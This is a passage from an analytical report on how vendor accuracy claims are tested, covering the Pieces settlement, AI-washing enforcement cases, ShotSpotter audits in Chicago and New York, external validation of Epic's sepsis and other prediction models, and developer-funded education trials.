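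In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found these figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time. Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The company said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in these summaries.

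Because there was no standard, Pieces had good reason to write its own definition, but a hospital could not know which errors counted as severe unless Pieces explained it. An invented allergy presumably would count, but a wrong date for an old operation might not. The quoted rate also has no unit, such as sentences or summaries. If 1 in 100,000 sentences contained a severe error and a typical summary had 20 sentences, about 1 summary in 5,000 would contain one.

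Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises such a metric in the next five years, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculates it. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* explains that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces also may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and it must tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses. It paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, suggests that businesses could turn these duties into questions for any generative AI vendor.

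If Pieces disclosed its definition and method, it would be roughly as transparent as Intercom and Zendesk already are. A hospital could see what the company counts, but not how many severe errors its method misses. An auditor could estimate that number by checking summaries against patients' records, if the auditor were independent enough to report a bad result.

### How many summaries someone must check

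A rate this low takes an enormous sample to support. Suppose that the true rate is exactly 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries. A reviewer who checks n summaries chosen at random will find no severe error with probability

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%, so that a product that just misses the advertised standard would pass by luck only one time in 20. Solving for n gives about 3 / 0.00001, or 300,000 summaries. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which is where the 3 comes from.) By the same shortcut, a hospital that checks 1,000 summaries and finds no severe error can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

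A sample of 300,000 summaries is enough only if the reviewers find no severe errors. If they find one, the sample has to grow to about 474,000, and if they find two, to about 630,000. Pieces could easily need a larger sample even if its claim were true. If the true rate were half the advertised limit, 300,000 summaries would contain 1.5 severe errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 22%.

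Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so a sample of 300,000 would have been less than 6% of them. Reading the sample would have been harder than finding it. If a physician needed three minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years full-time.

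A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system selects summaries at random, a second AI model flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects those. On this description, the physician probably never sees an error that the second model misses. If that model catches only half of the severe errors, a clean result must cover 600,000 summaries instead of 300,000. Automatic checks can catch a much smaller share, as Lumivate's did with its ordering agent.

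Pieces could estimate how many severe errors its second model misses by planting some in copies of real summaries and counting how many the model flags. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this method would probably underestimate the misses somewhat. The sample would also have to cover all the hospitals, since the model's accuracy may vary with each hospital's records. A software update during the review could change the error rate, which would make the earlier summaries poor evidence about the current version.

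Pieces may have had evidence of this quality. Its spokesperson said Texas received "extensive" documentation of the classification system, the reported metrics and the calculations behind them. The settlement did not establish the true rate, and the two sides continued to disagree about it.

### The duty to have evidence

The law that applies to a published rate depends on who received it. US securities law forbids a company raising money to misstate a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor, or to omit such a fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. This rule covered Presto's 95% even though the number may have been accurate as a measure of how often restaurant staff intervened. Consumer protection law covers what a vendor tells buyers, and Texas applied it to claims aimed at hospitals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces similar rules nationally. Its guidance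 warns that a claim about AI may be deceptive if it lacks scientific support or holds only for certain users or conditions, as Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) explains.

A duty to substantiate claims makes an authority's work easier because investigators can challenge a rate without establishing anything about the true rate. They can ask the vendor for its evidence and show that it doesn't support the claim. Suppose a company checked 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors. That would support a claim of fewer than 30 severe errors per 100,000 summaries. An advertisement promising fewer than 1 per 100,000 would be unsubstantiated, even if it later turned out to be true.

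The FTC's settlement with Air AI in March 2026 shows how little money such a case may recover. Air AI sold licences and other services to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that since at least February 2023 the company had misrepresented how well its services performed, how much buyers would earn and whether they could get refunds. The proposed order bans the company from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. It also sets a judgment of $18 million but suspends all but $50,000 because the company and its operators cannot pay. Much of the complaint concerned earnings and refunds, so the case is only an indirect guide to how the FTC would treat an inflated success rate.

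### What investigators can find, and when

The power to demand records matters most when outsiders can't tell from the product whether the claim is true. A driver at a Presto restaurant heard an automated voice and had no sign that someone in another country had typed the order. The executives' messages made this clear, but outsiders would have had little chance of seeing them without an investigation.

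People inside Presto already knew roughly how much the software did on its own, and the government alleges the same about Nate. Investigators only had to find out what those people knew. If a company has never measured its true rate, its records won't contain one, and an authority would have to measure it. For a claim like the one Pieces made, that could mean checking hundreds of thousands of medical summaries. Even in the Presto case, the SEC established how many orders people had entered but didn't test how often drivers got the food they had asked for.

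Enforcement also comes late. The SEC objected to statements that Presto began making in November 2021, but its order came more than three years later. The alleged deception at Nate began in 2019, six years before the charges, which came over two years after the company closed. The FTC sued Air AI about two and a half years after the earliest conduct in its complaint. An investigation can change a company's behaviour while still under way, as happened when Presto revised its filings in 2023. But Nate's investors got their first public warning from a journalist, nearly three years before the charges. The SEC says they lost tens of millions of dollars.

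Fines do little to deter a start-up that expects either to succeed or to go bankrupt, but its executives may worry more about prison. Saniger faces up to 20 years on each count. Quinn Emanuel also describes Kubient, an advertising technology company that claimed its AI product prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rivals. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data to support this. Prosecutors brought a separate criminal case against Kubient's former chief executive, who pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day.

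The SEC still appears interested in such cases. The actions against Saniger were the Trump administration's first over "AI washing", or exaggerating a product's use of AI, according to Leiva (2025). Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC's overall enforcement numbers have fallen, but that its enforcement leaders have signalled more cases about core fraud, including false disclosures.

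Presto published figures above 95% for a product whose first in-house version could not complete a single order on its own. Authorities will probably not challenge more moderate exaggeration. For example, they would struggle to call a customer service vendor's figure deceptive if the vendor counts silence as success and publishes that rule, so the vendor's customers have to correct for it themselves.

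## ShotSpotter: accuracy counted from the errors that customers report

Customers can correct a vendor's accuracy figure only if they look for the product's errors. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Its seller, SoundThinking, which was also called ShotSpotter until April 2023, calculates an accuracy of about 97% from the errors that police departments choose to report.

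ShotSpotter classifies sounds and a person makes the final decision, so it is not an AI agent. But its accuracy rate raises the same problem as an agent's success rate. Official auditors in Chicago and New York have compared its alerts with police records.

The sensors pick up loud, sudden sounds. Software discards those that are clearly not gunshots and uses several sensors to locate the others. A company employee then listens to the recording, studies the waveform and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. The Associated Press quoted a company document that has reviewers consider whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree".

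### How the company arrives at 97%

ShotSpotter has advertised a 97% accuracy rate, including a 0.5% false positive rate, "derived directly from police department reporting". A department that believes an alert was wrong, or that the system missed a shooting, can tell the company, which investigates and decides whether it made an error. Errors include sending a false alert, dismissing real gunfire, failing to detect a shot and placing one more than 25 metres from its true location. The company may reject the report, for instance because the shot was fired indoors, where the system isn't meant to detect it. An alert that nobody complains about counts as correct, much as Intercom counts an end user's silence as a resolution.

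Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts in a year, of which 800 are gunfire and 200 are fireworks or other bangs. If officers report 100 of the false alerts and the company accepts every report, the accuracy calculated from those reports is 90%. The next year the mix of alerts is the same, but the department is short of staff and officers report only 30 of the false ones. The calculated accuracy rises to 97%, although the microphones, the software and the reviewers are no better.

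In that second year, customers don't report 170 of the 200 false alerts, a false success rate of 85%. Another city with only 30 false alerts, all reported, would also show 97% accuracy, and nobody could use the company's error log to tell the two cities apart.

Officers probably report some kinds of error more readily than others. When a person is shot and no alert arrives, the department knows that the system failed. Officers who search an empty street and find nothing may not know whether the alert was false, and they have other calls to answer. The company's 2022 figures fit this pattern. The total error rate was 2.37%, and false alerts made up only 0.36 percentage points of that. However, false alerts could also be this low because reviewers are very good at rejecting fireworks.

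### The review that the company commissioned

The company cites an outside review that it commissioned as confirmation of its accuracy. The cover of Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) reads "Prepared for: ShotSpotter". A later edition, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), put accuracy for 2022 at 97.63%, based on 270,367 alerts. The rates for the three previous years ranged from 97.42% to 97.82%.

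The company supplied all the data the consultants used, including its count of alerts, its list of the errors that clients had reported, its verdict on each one, and samples of the monthly scorecards it sends to clients. The consultants checked that the scorecards matched the underlying data and recalculated the rate. This is good evidence that the company calculated the rate correctly. But an auditor with no financial tie to the company would also have found about 97% from the same data, because the data include only the errors that clients reported.

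The consultants tried to test for this problem. When they removed the clients that reported the fewest errors, up to the lowest tenth, the accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It also changed by less than a point when they assumed that those clients had reported as often as the client at the tenth percentile and that every extra report was a genuine error. Further tests varied the quality of feedback required, and none gave a rate significantly different from 97%.

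These tests would detect a few silent clients in a group that otherwise reports well, but not under-reporting by nearly everyone. For example, ten cities like the one above might each have 1,000 alerts, 200 of them false. If nine cities report 30 errors each and the tenth reports none, the overall accuracy calculated from their reports is 97.3%. Removing the silent city lowers it only to 97.0%, while the true rate is 80%. A more informative check would investigate every alert a few departments received in a month and compare the errors found with the errors those departments had reported.

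SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the advocacy group's charges that the review is unreliable and that the company has never published results from validation testing, in which a developer tries a system on sounds whose source is known. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article from Stanford, argues that the company has largely ignored such testing and that its accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis.

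### What police found in Chicago

Chicago's Office of Inspector General published *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* in 2021, when the city was the company's largest customer, with a three-year contract worth $33 million. The inspectors looked up the outcome officers had recorded for each of the 50,176 alerts that sent police to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021.

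Officers had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of the alerts, and in 4,556 of those the outcome was a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome, or 9.1% of all alerts. The inspectors classified crimes generously, counting every homicide as gun-related even though about a tenth of the city's homicides in 2020 were not fatal shootings. But they also kept alerts that the dispatch system had tagged as duplicates, so one burst of gunfire could appear more than once in the total.

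The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that responses to alerts "rarely produce evidence of a gun-related crime". It did not conclude that the other alerts were false, and it warned that poor police records might be obscuring some of the system's benefits. It made no recommendations.

The inspectors also found an effect of the alerts that the accuracy rate does not measure. They read 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a specific alert. In ten, officers had cited how often alerts generally occurred in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. If some of those alerts were false, the errors also harmed the people stopped, who had no way to enter them in the company's log.

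### What New York's contract measured

New York's police department had paid the company $45.4 million by June 2023. Its contract sets a performance target of 90%, and SoundThinking (2024) has described this as an obligation to maintain a "90% accuracy rate". The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, gives the formula:

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

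False alarms raise this score slightly, because each one counts as a published alert. In Manhattan in July 2022, the company published 95 alerts, missed 7 shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, for a score of 84%. Another 67 alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even if all of them had been for fireworks. The auditors did not suggest that the company inflated its alerts, and officers sent to 67 more false alarms might well have complained. But the contract gave the company no direct reward for avoiding false alarms.

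The contract penalised missed shootings. If the company scored below 90% in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owed the city two weeks' fees for that borough. It missed the target in Manhattan in eight months of 2022, and the city deducted credits for two quarters. By early 2023 the score was above 90% in all five boroughs.

Even the count of missed shootings depends on somebody noticing them. The police learn of one from a 911 call or a patrol, then tell the company. Edgeworth's reviews cite a finding from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, that 88% of gunfire goes unreported to police. The company's supporters use this to show why cities need sensors. If it is right, though, most of the shots that the sensors miss will also go unreported, and the 90% score will leave them out. (The Brookings estimate itself relied on ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts in those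 data would have looked like gunfire that nobody reported.)

The auditors then examined what officers found in eight sampled months of 2022 and 2023. They counted an alert as confirmed if there was physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. Between 8% and 20% of alerts met this standard. The auditors had picked one of the months because it had the lowest performance score, so the sample was not random.

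| Alerts in New York, June 2023 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as shootings | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

The 47 unfounded alerts are hard to reconcile with the company's own false-alert rate of 0.36%, which would mean only three or four false alerts out of 940. New York may have had an unusually bad month, and officers may have misjudged some scenes. The company's error count may also be missing most of the false alerts that officers recognise.

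The police department objected that its records show only what officers found at the scene, and that later evidence might confirm more shootings. The New York City Comptroller replied that the department could track those later confirmations but does not. The department also values the system for its speed. The auditors calculated that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor shots, and the department pointed out that people may hesitate before calling. In 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, nobody had called 911. But officers also spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm.

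### Whether an unconfirmed alert is a false one

An alert that police can't confirm may still have been real gunfire. A person can fire into the air and drive off before the police arrive, and officers searching in the dark can miss a shell casing. Critics are therefore wrong when they infer, as they sometimes do, that a system with 13% of its alerts confirmed is wrong 87% of the time. The audit's figures for June 2023 are consistent with anywhere from 13% of alerts being correct, if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were.

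The missing quantity is how often officers find evidence when somebody really has fired a gun. Let g be the share of alerts that are real gunfire, and e the share of those for which officers find evidence. If officers never confirm a false alert, then

confirmed share = g × e.

If officers confirm gunfire in 13% of alerts, the share of alerts that are real depends on how often officers find evidence when there was gunfire. That share could be 95% if they find evidence only 14% of the time, 50% if they find it 26% of the time, or 20% if they find it 65% of the time.

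A city could estimate e from shootings recorded by its street cameras. It would count how often the first officers at those scenes found casings, damage or a witness without using the video, then recalculate the confirmed share of alerts, again without video evidence. The estimate would need some adjustment, because shootings on camera may happen in busier places where witnesses are easier to find. Even a rough estimate would show whether most unconfirmed alerts are likely to be real.

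In a controlled firing test, police would fire live rounds and set off fireworks at times and places unknown to the company's reviewers, then count how many of each produced an alert. The result would not directly give the share of alerts that are false, because that also depends on how many other bangs occur in a neighbourhood. Suppose reviewers publish alerts for every shot and for 2% of other bangs. In a district with 100 shots and 500 other bangs a month, 10 of 110 alerts would be false. With 5,000 other bangs, 100 of 200 alerts would be false.

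### What cities have decided

The New York auditors recommended that the police not renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation, and that they publish the share of alerts confirmed as shootings. The department rejected the first recommendation, saying that losing the system might endanger the public. It neither accepted nor rejected the second, but warned that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it.

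Other cities are divided. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). allAfrica's *Did Cape Town's Gunshot Detection System Work?* (2026) reports that Cape Town stopped using the system in mid-2026, ten years after its first pilot. Phoenix voted in December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on a rival product, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) cites an internal police evaluation in which response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. Faster responses may be a real benefit, but they don't show how many of the alerts were gunfire.

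Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 and is now considering a replacement. Homicides fell by about 29% in 2025, the first full year without the system, and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that used to have sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Many other things affect homicides, so these figures don't settle whether the sensors helped. In October 2026 the city's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a trial in six police districts, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims". Nine firms, including SoundThinking, have bid for the eventual contract.

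The trial could produce the measurement that the earlier audits lacked, if the city defines a false alert in advance and investigates a random sample of alerts whether or not officers complain. But it may come too late to affect the purchase. Chicago's voters backed the technology's return in November, and Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reports that the trial could begin early in 2027. Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026) reports that on 18 November the city council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. If she awards one by then, the city will have chosen a vendor before testing its claims.

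## Epic's hospital prediction models: the seller's figures against the hospitals'

A hospital usually learns what happened to its patients, so it can check a vendor's predictions against its own medical records, whereas police often can't tell whether a ShotSpotter alert was real. Researchers at more than 30 sites have checked models this way from Epic Systems, which has 41% of the inpatient market for electronic health records. This kind of test, done by people other than the maker on data from other sites, is called external validation.

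Epic sells hospitals prediction models, not AI agents. Its sepsis model, for example, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as a score from 0 to 100 that it updates every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff receive an alert and decide what to do. The models are relevant to this report because Epic has given its own figures for a product that many customers have also measured.

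### Ranking patients and raising alarms

Epic and the hospitals both mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients who develop sepsis scored 40 and 10, and three who don't scored 20, 8 and 5. There are six ways to pair a patient who develops sepsis with one who doesn't. The model ranks five of those pairs correctly, all but the 10 and the 20, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

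The AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing hospitals. For the nurses and doctors who have to deal with the alerts, the positive predictive value is more useful. It is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition.

The share of a model's alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common real cases are, as it does for ShotSpotter's gunfire alerts. It can therefore differ widely between two hospitals even if the model's AUROC is the same in both. If a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of everyone else, 24% of its alerts are correct in a hospital where 50 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, but fewer than 6% are correct where only 10 in 1,000 do.

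### What the hospitals measured

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. It calculated an average for each of the five Epic models that had at least two studies. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | AUROC from Epic | AUROC from hospitals | Studies |
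|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 3 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 5 |
| Deterioration | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 7 |

The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed about as well as Epic reported. The readmission model fell only slightly short of Epic's figure. Patel and colleagues count it among three models for which Epic's interval lies entirely above theirs, but at two decimal places the intervals touch at 0.73. Epic's interval also comes from a single site, so it accounts for chance in that site's sample of patients but not for differences between hospitals. One hospital in North Carolina measured 0.76, better than Epic's figure.

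The gap for the end-of-life index is probably smaller than the averages suggest. The largest of its three studies followed 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two covered 1,283 and 871 cancer patients and found 0.73 and 0.71. Ranking patients by their risk of dying is harder when all of them are seriously ill. When results disagree this much, the averaging method gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones, so the two cancer studies lowered the average to 0.76. But even the largest study's 0.82 is well below Epic's 0.89.

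The sepsis gap is harder to dismiss. The three studies produced 11 results, from 0.54 to 0.72, and none reached the bottom of Epic's range. But nine came from one network of hospitals and the other two from the University of Michigan, so the results are less independent than they look. Some studies outside the review had more favorable results. One found 0.83, the top of Epic's range, when it identified sepsis from diagnosis codes.

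For every model in the table, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will match either Epic's figure or the hospitals' average. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff.

Patients and outside researchers can't easily check how Epic arrived at its figures, because Epic publishes them in briefs that require a customer login. Even researchers with access have quoted different numbers. For the second version of the sepsis model, one team cites an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, which it attributes to a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. Another gives Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88.

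### The 2022 sepsis model

Epic released the original sepsis model in 2018 and a replacement in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the replacement by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the 2022 model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. This time the results broadly confirmed Epic's figures. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. One system was just below Epic's range, one was within it and two were above it.

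The researchers also ran the original model on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model scored higher at every site. Because the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same, this is good evidence of a real improvement.

To compare alerts, they set each system's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits were then true cases, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, at 0.92, but only 20% of its flagged visits involved sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, at 0.85, but 26% of its flagged visits involved sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

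An alert can also affect whether it is counted as correct. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if there were signs of organ failure and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order those in a doubtful case, it may count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the new model arrived. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, so the check can't rule out an effect that both models shared. Untreated sepsis doesn't appear in the data at all, just as unreported gunshots are missing from ShotSpotter's error count.

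### The cases Epic advised leaving out

Epic's tests had shown that the 2022 model's scores were unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available yet, and Epic recommended ignoring those scores. Wong and colleagues followed this advice. That left no usable score for patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, so the study excluded them, which removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases.

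To find out what share of all its sepsis patients the model will flag in advance, a hospital has to add those cases back. The last column below includes them as not flagged.

| Health system | AUROC | Flagged visits that were sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
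| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

At Michigan, for instance, the model flagged 60% of the 69.9% of cases that remained, or 42% of the total.

The exclusion is defensible because no model can give much warning about a patient who arrives already ill, and emergency department staff may recognise such a patient without help. Wong and colleagues also reported the exclusion, with the share for each site. But the AUROC alone does not reflect it, and a buyer who read "60% of sepsis cases" without knowing about the exclusion would expect too much. The exclusion's effect also depends on how quickly a hospital does its blood tests, which is unrelated to the quality of the model.

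### How far ahead a prediction counts

Suppose the model flags a patient at noon and sepsis begins at 10 p.m. The alert is correct if researchers count any sepsis in the next 12 hours, but a false alarm if they count only the next four. This period is called the time horizon, and the choice of horizon can change the results severalfold.

The 13% to 26% above counts each hospital visit once. Wong and colleagues also judged every 15-minute score separately. When sepsis had to occur within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 of them to find one case. The share rose to 3% to 5% within 12 hours, and to 13% to 26% when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. But the AUROC fell from 0.75–0.86 at four hours to 0.72–0.83 for the whole stay, presumably because an event days away is harder to predict.

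A hospital that sends a nurse to the patient after each alert should judge the alerts by what happens in the next few hours, while one that uses them to list patients to watch can reasonably judge them over the whole stay. Hospitals can also mute repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces the number staff must handle but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The original model shows the same pattern. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. Sepsis followed within Epic's recommended six-hour window in 550 of those visits, or 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raises the number to 2,253, or 31.4%, but in about half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis had begun, so the larger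 figure includes many alerts that were too late to serve as warnings.

Counting by patient can inflate a model's results in another way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2022 model, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when counted by patient but 0.62 when counted by prediction with an eight-hour horizon. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from about six false alerts per true alert to 24.

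Part of the difference comes from how researchers choose which score to use. In this study, the count by patient used a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Those patients had a median stay of under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, so most had little time to get a high score by chance.

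As an extreme example, suppose a model assigns scores at random, and one patient gets 20 scores before developing sepsis while another gets 10 before going home. The highest of the 30 scores is twice as likely to belong to the sepsis patient, so the model ranks the pair correctly two times in three. Across pairs like this, its AUROC would be 0.67, even though the scores contain no information about the patients. Real scores change slowly from one quarter-hour to the next, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

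Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge, however, that results like their 0.62 depend on choices of method. They started counting two hours after admission, when the easiest cases may already have passed, and compared patients hour by hour. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC stayed at 0.75 or above for horizons of four and 12 hours. The two studies' results are closer for the alerts, about 95% or more of which are false over the next several hours.

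### Why the original sepsis model fell short

Epic and the hospitals may have used different definitions of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. They ran the 2022 model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, then scored it against three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one Epic used to train the model, and 0.94 under one used for reporting hospital quality. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, so the 0.09 difference between the lowest and highest results came from the definition alone.

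The gap between the hospitals' average for the original model and Epic's range was 0.11 to 0.18, so a difference in definitions could explain a good part of it. Ostermayer and colleagues report that Epic developed the original model with a definition based on lactic acid, which is measured in blood, while they used a different one. But a study of the successor model can't show how large the effect was for the original, and changing the definition can raise an AUROC as well as lower it.

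Differences between patients could explain just as much. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, even with the same definition. The choice of patients also matters within one organisation. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department treated and sent home. Few of them had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below the sick patients. Its AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A vendor and a hospital using the same model and definition could therefore report AUROCs that differ by 0.14 if only one of them counted the people who went home.

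Epic's figures for the original model came from only three sites. A model can learn patterns specific to the hospitals where it was developed, such as when doctors order a certain test, and these may not hold elsewhere. Three sites may also be favourable by chance. In the nine-hospital network, the best three hospitals averaged about 0.71 and the worst three about 0.57, so testing at only three of them could have produced either figure.

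Local training should reduce this problem, and the gap largely disappeared with the 2022 model. But Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to local training alone. In the Boston study, the version without local training reached 0.86 when counted by patient, about the same as Epic's figure.

The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score may rise because of what the doctor has noticed. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and others in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment. If Epic gave late scores more credit in its tests than the hospitals did in theirs, its figure would have been higher.

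The evidence on this point is mixed for the 2022 model. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC dropped by only about 0.02 at the four health systems when they ignored scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that there was no significant drop, but their results include a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactic acid test.

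Epic might also have chosen to report its best results. None of these studies can test that, because none had a list of every site where Epic tried its models. The deterioration index matched its advertised figure, and two health systems got better results from the 2022 sepsis model than Epic had reported, which is some evidence that Epic doesn't select results habitually. The hospitals' results may be selective too. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, in which case the true gaps would be larger. I suspect the opposite can also happen with a famous product, since a finding that hundreds of hospitals rely on a poor model is easy to publish.

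Epic could settle much of this by sharing its original test data or by running the hospitals' analysis on that data. If the original model scored about 0.65 at Epic's three sites under the hospitals' definition and timing, the gap would come from how each side counted. If it still scored about 0.80, the gap would come from differences in the sites and their patients. Testing for selective reporting would also require Epic to disclose any sites it had left out.

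All of these figures measure how well a model predicts sepsis, not whether it helps patients live longer. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model had improved outcomes. That study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. But it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

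### Developers' trials of education programmes

It is hard to separate a seller's influence from other factors with only one vendor and a handful of models. Education researchers have more data, because many companies sell teaching programmes and both the companies and outsiders have tested them. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used trials from the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive the US Department of Education runs to help schools choose products.

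Effect sizes express how far a programme raised pupils' scores relative to the normal spread between pupils. For the same programme, studies that the developer conducted or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. If independent trials showed a programme lifting an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th, the developer's own trials would typically show a rise to about the 57th. Developers having better products to test can't explain the difference, because the comparison is between studies of the same programme.

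The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* gives more detail on an earlier draft, which covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. Effects in the developer studies were 70% larger on average. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, and for those the developer studies' effects were 80% larger. Wolf classed a study as the developer's even if the developer had commissioned an outside researcher to do it, as ShotSpotter did with its consultants. Researchers did not always disclose their funding, and Wolf often had to ask them who had paid.

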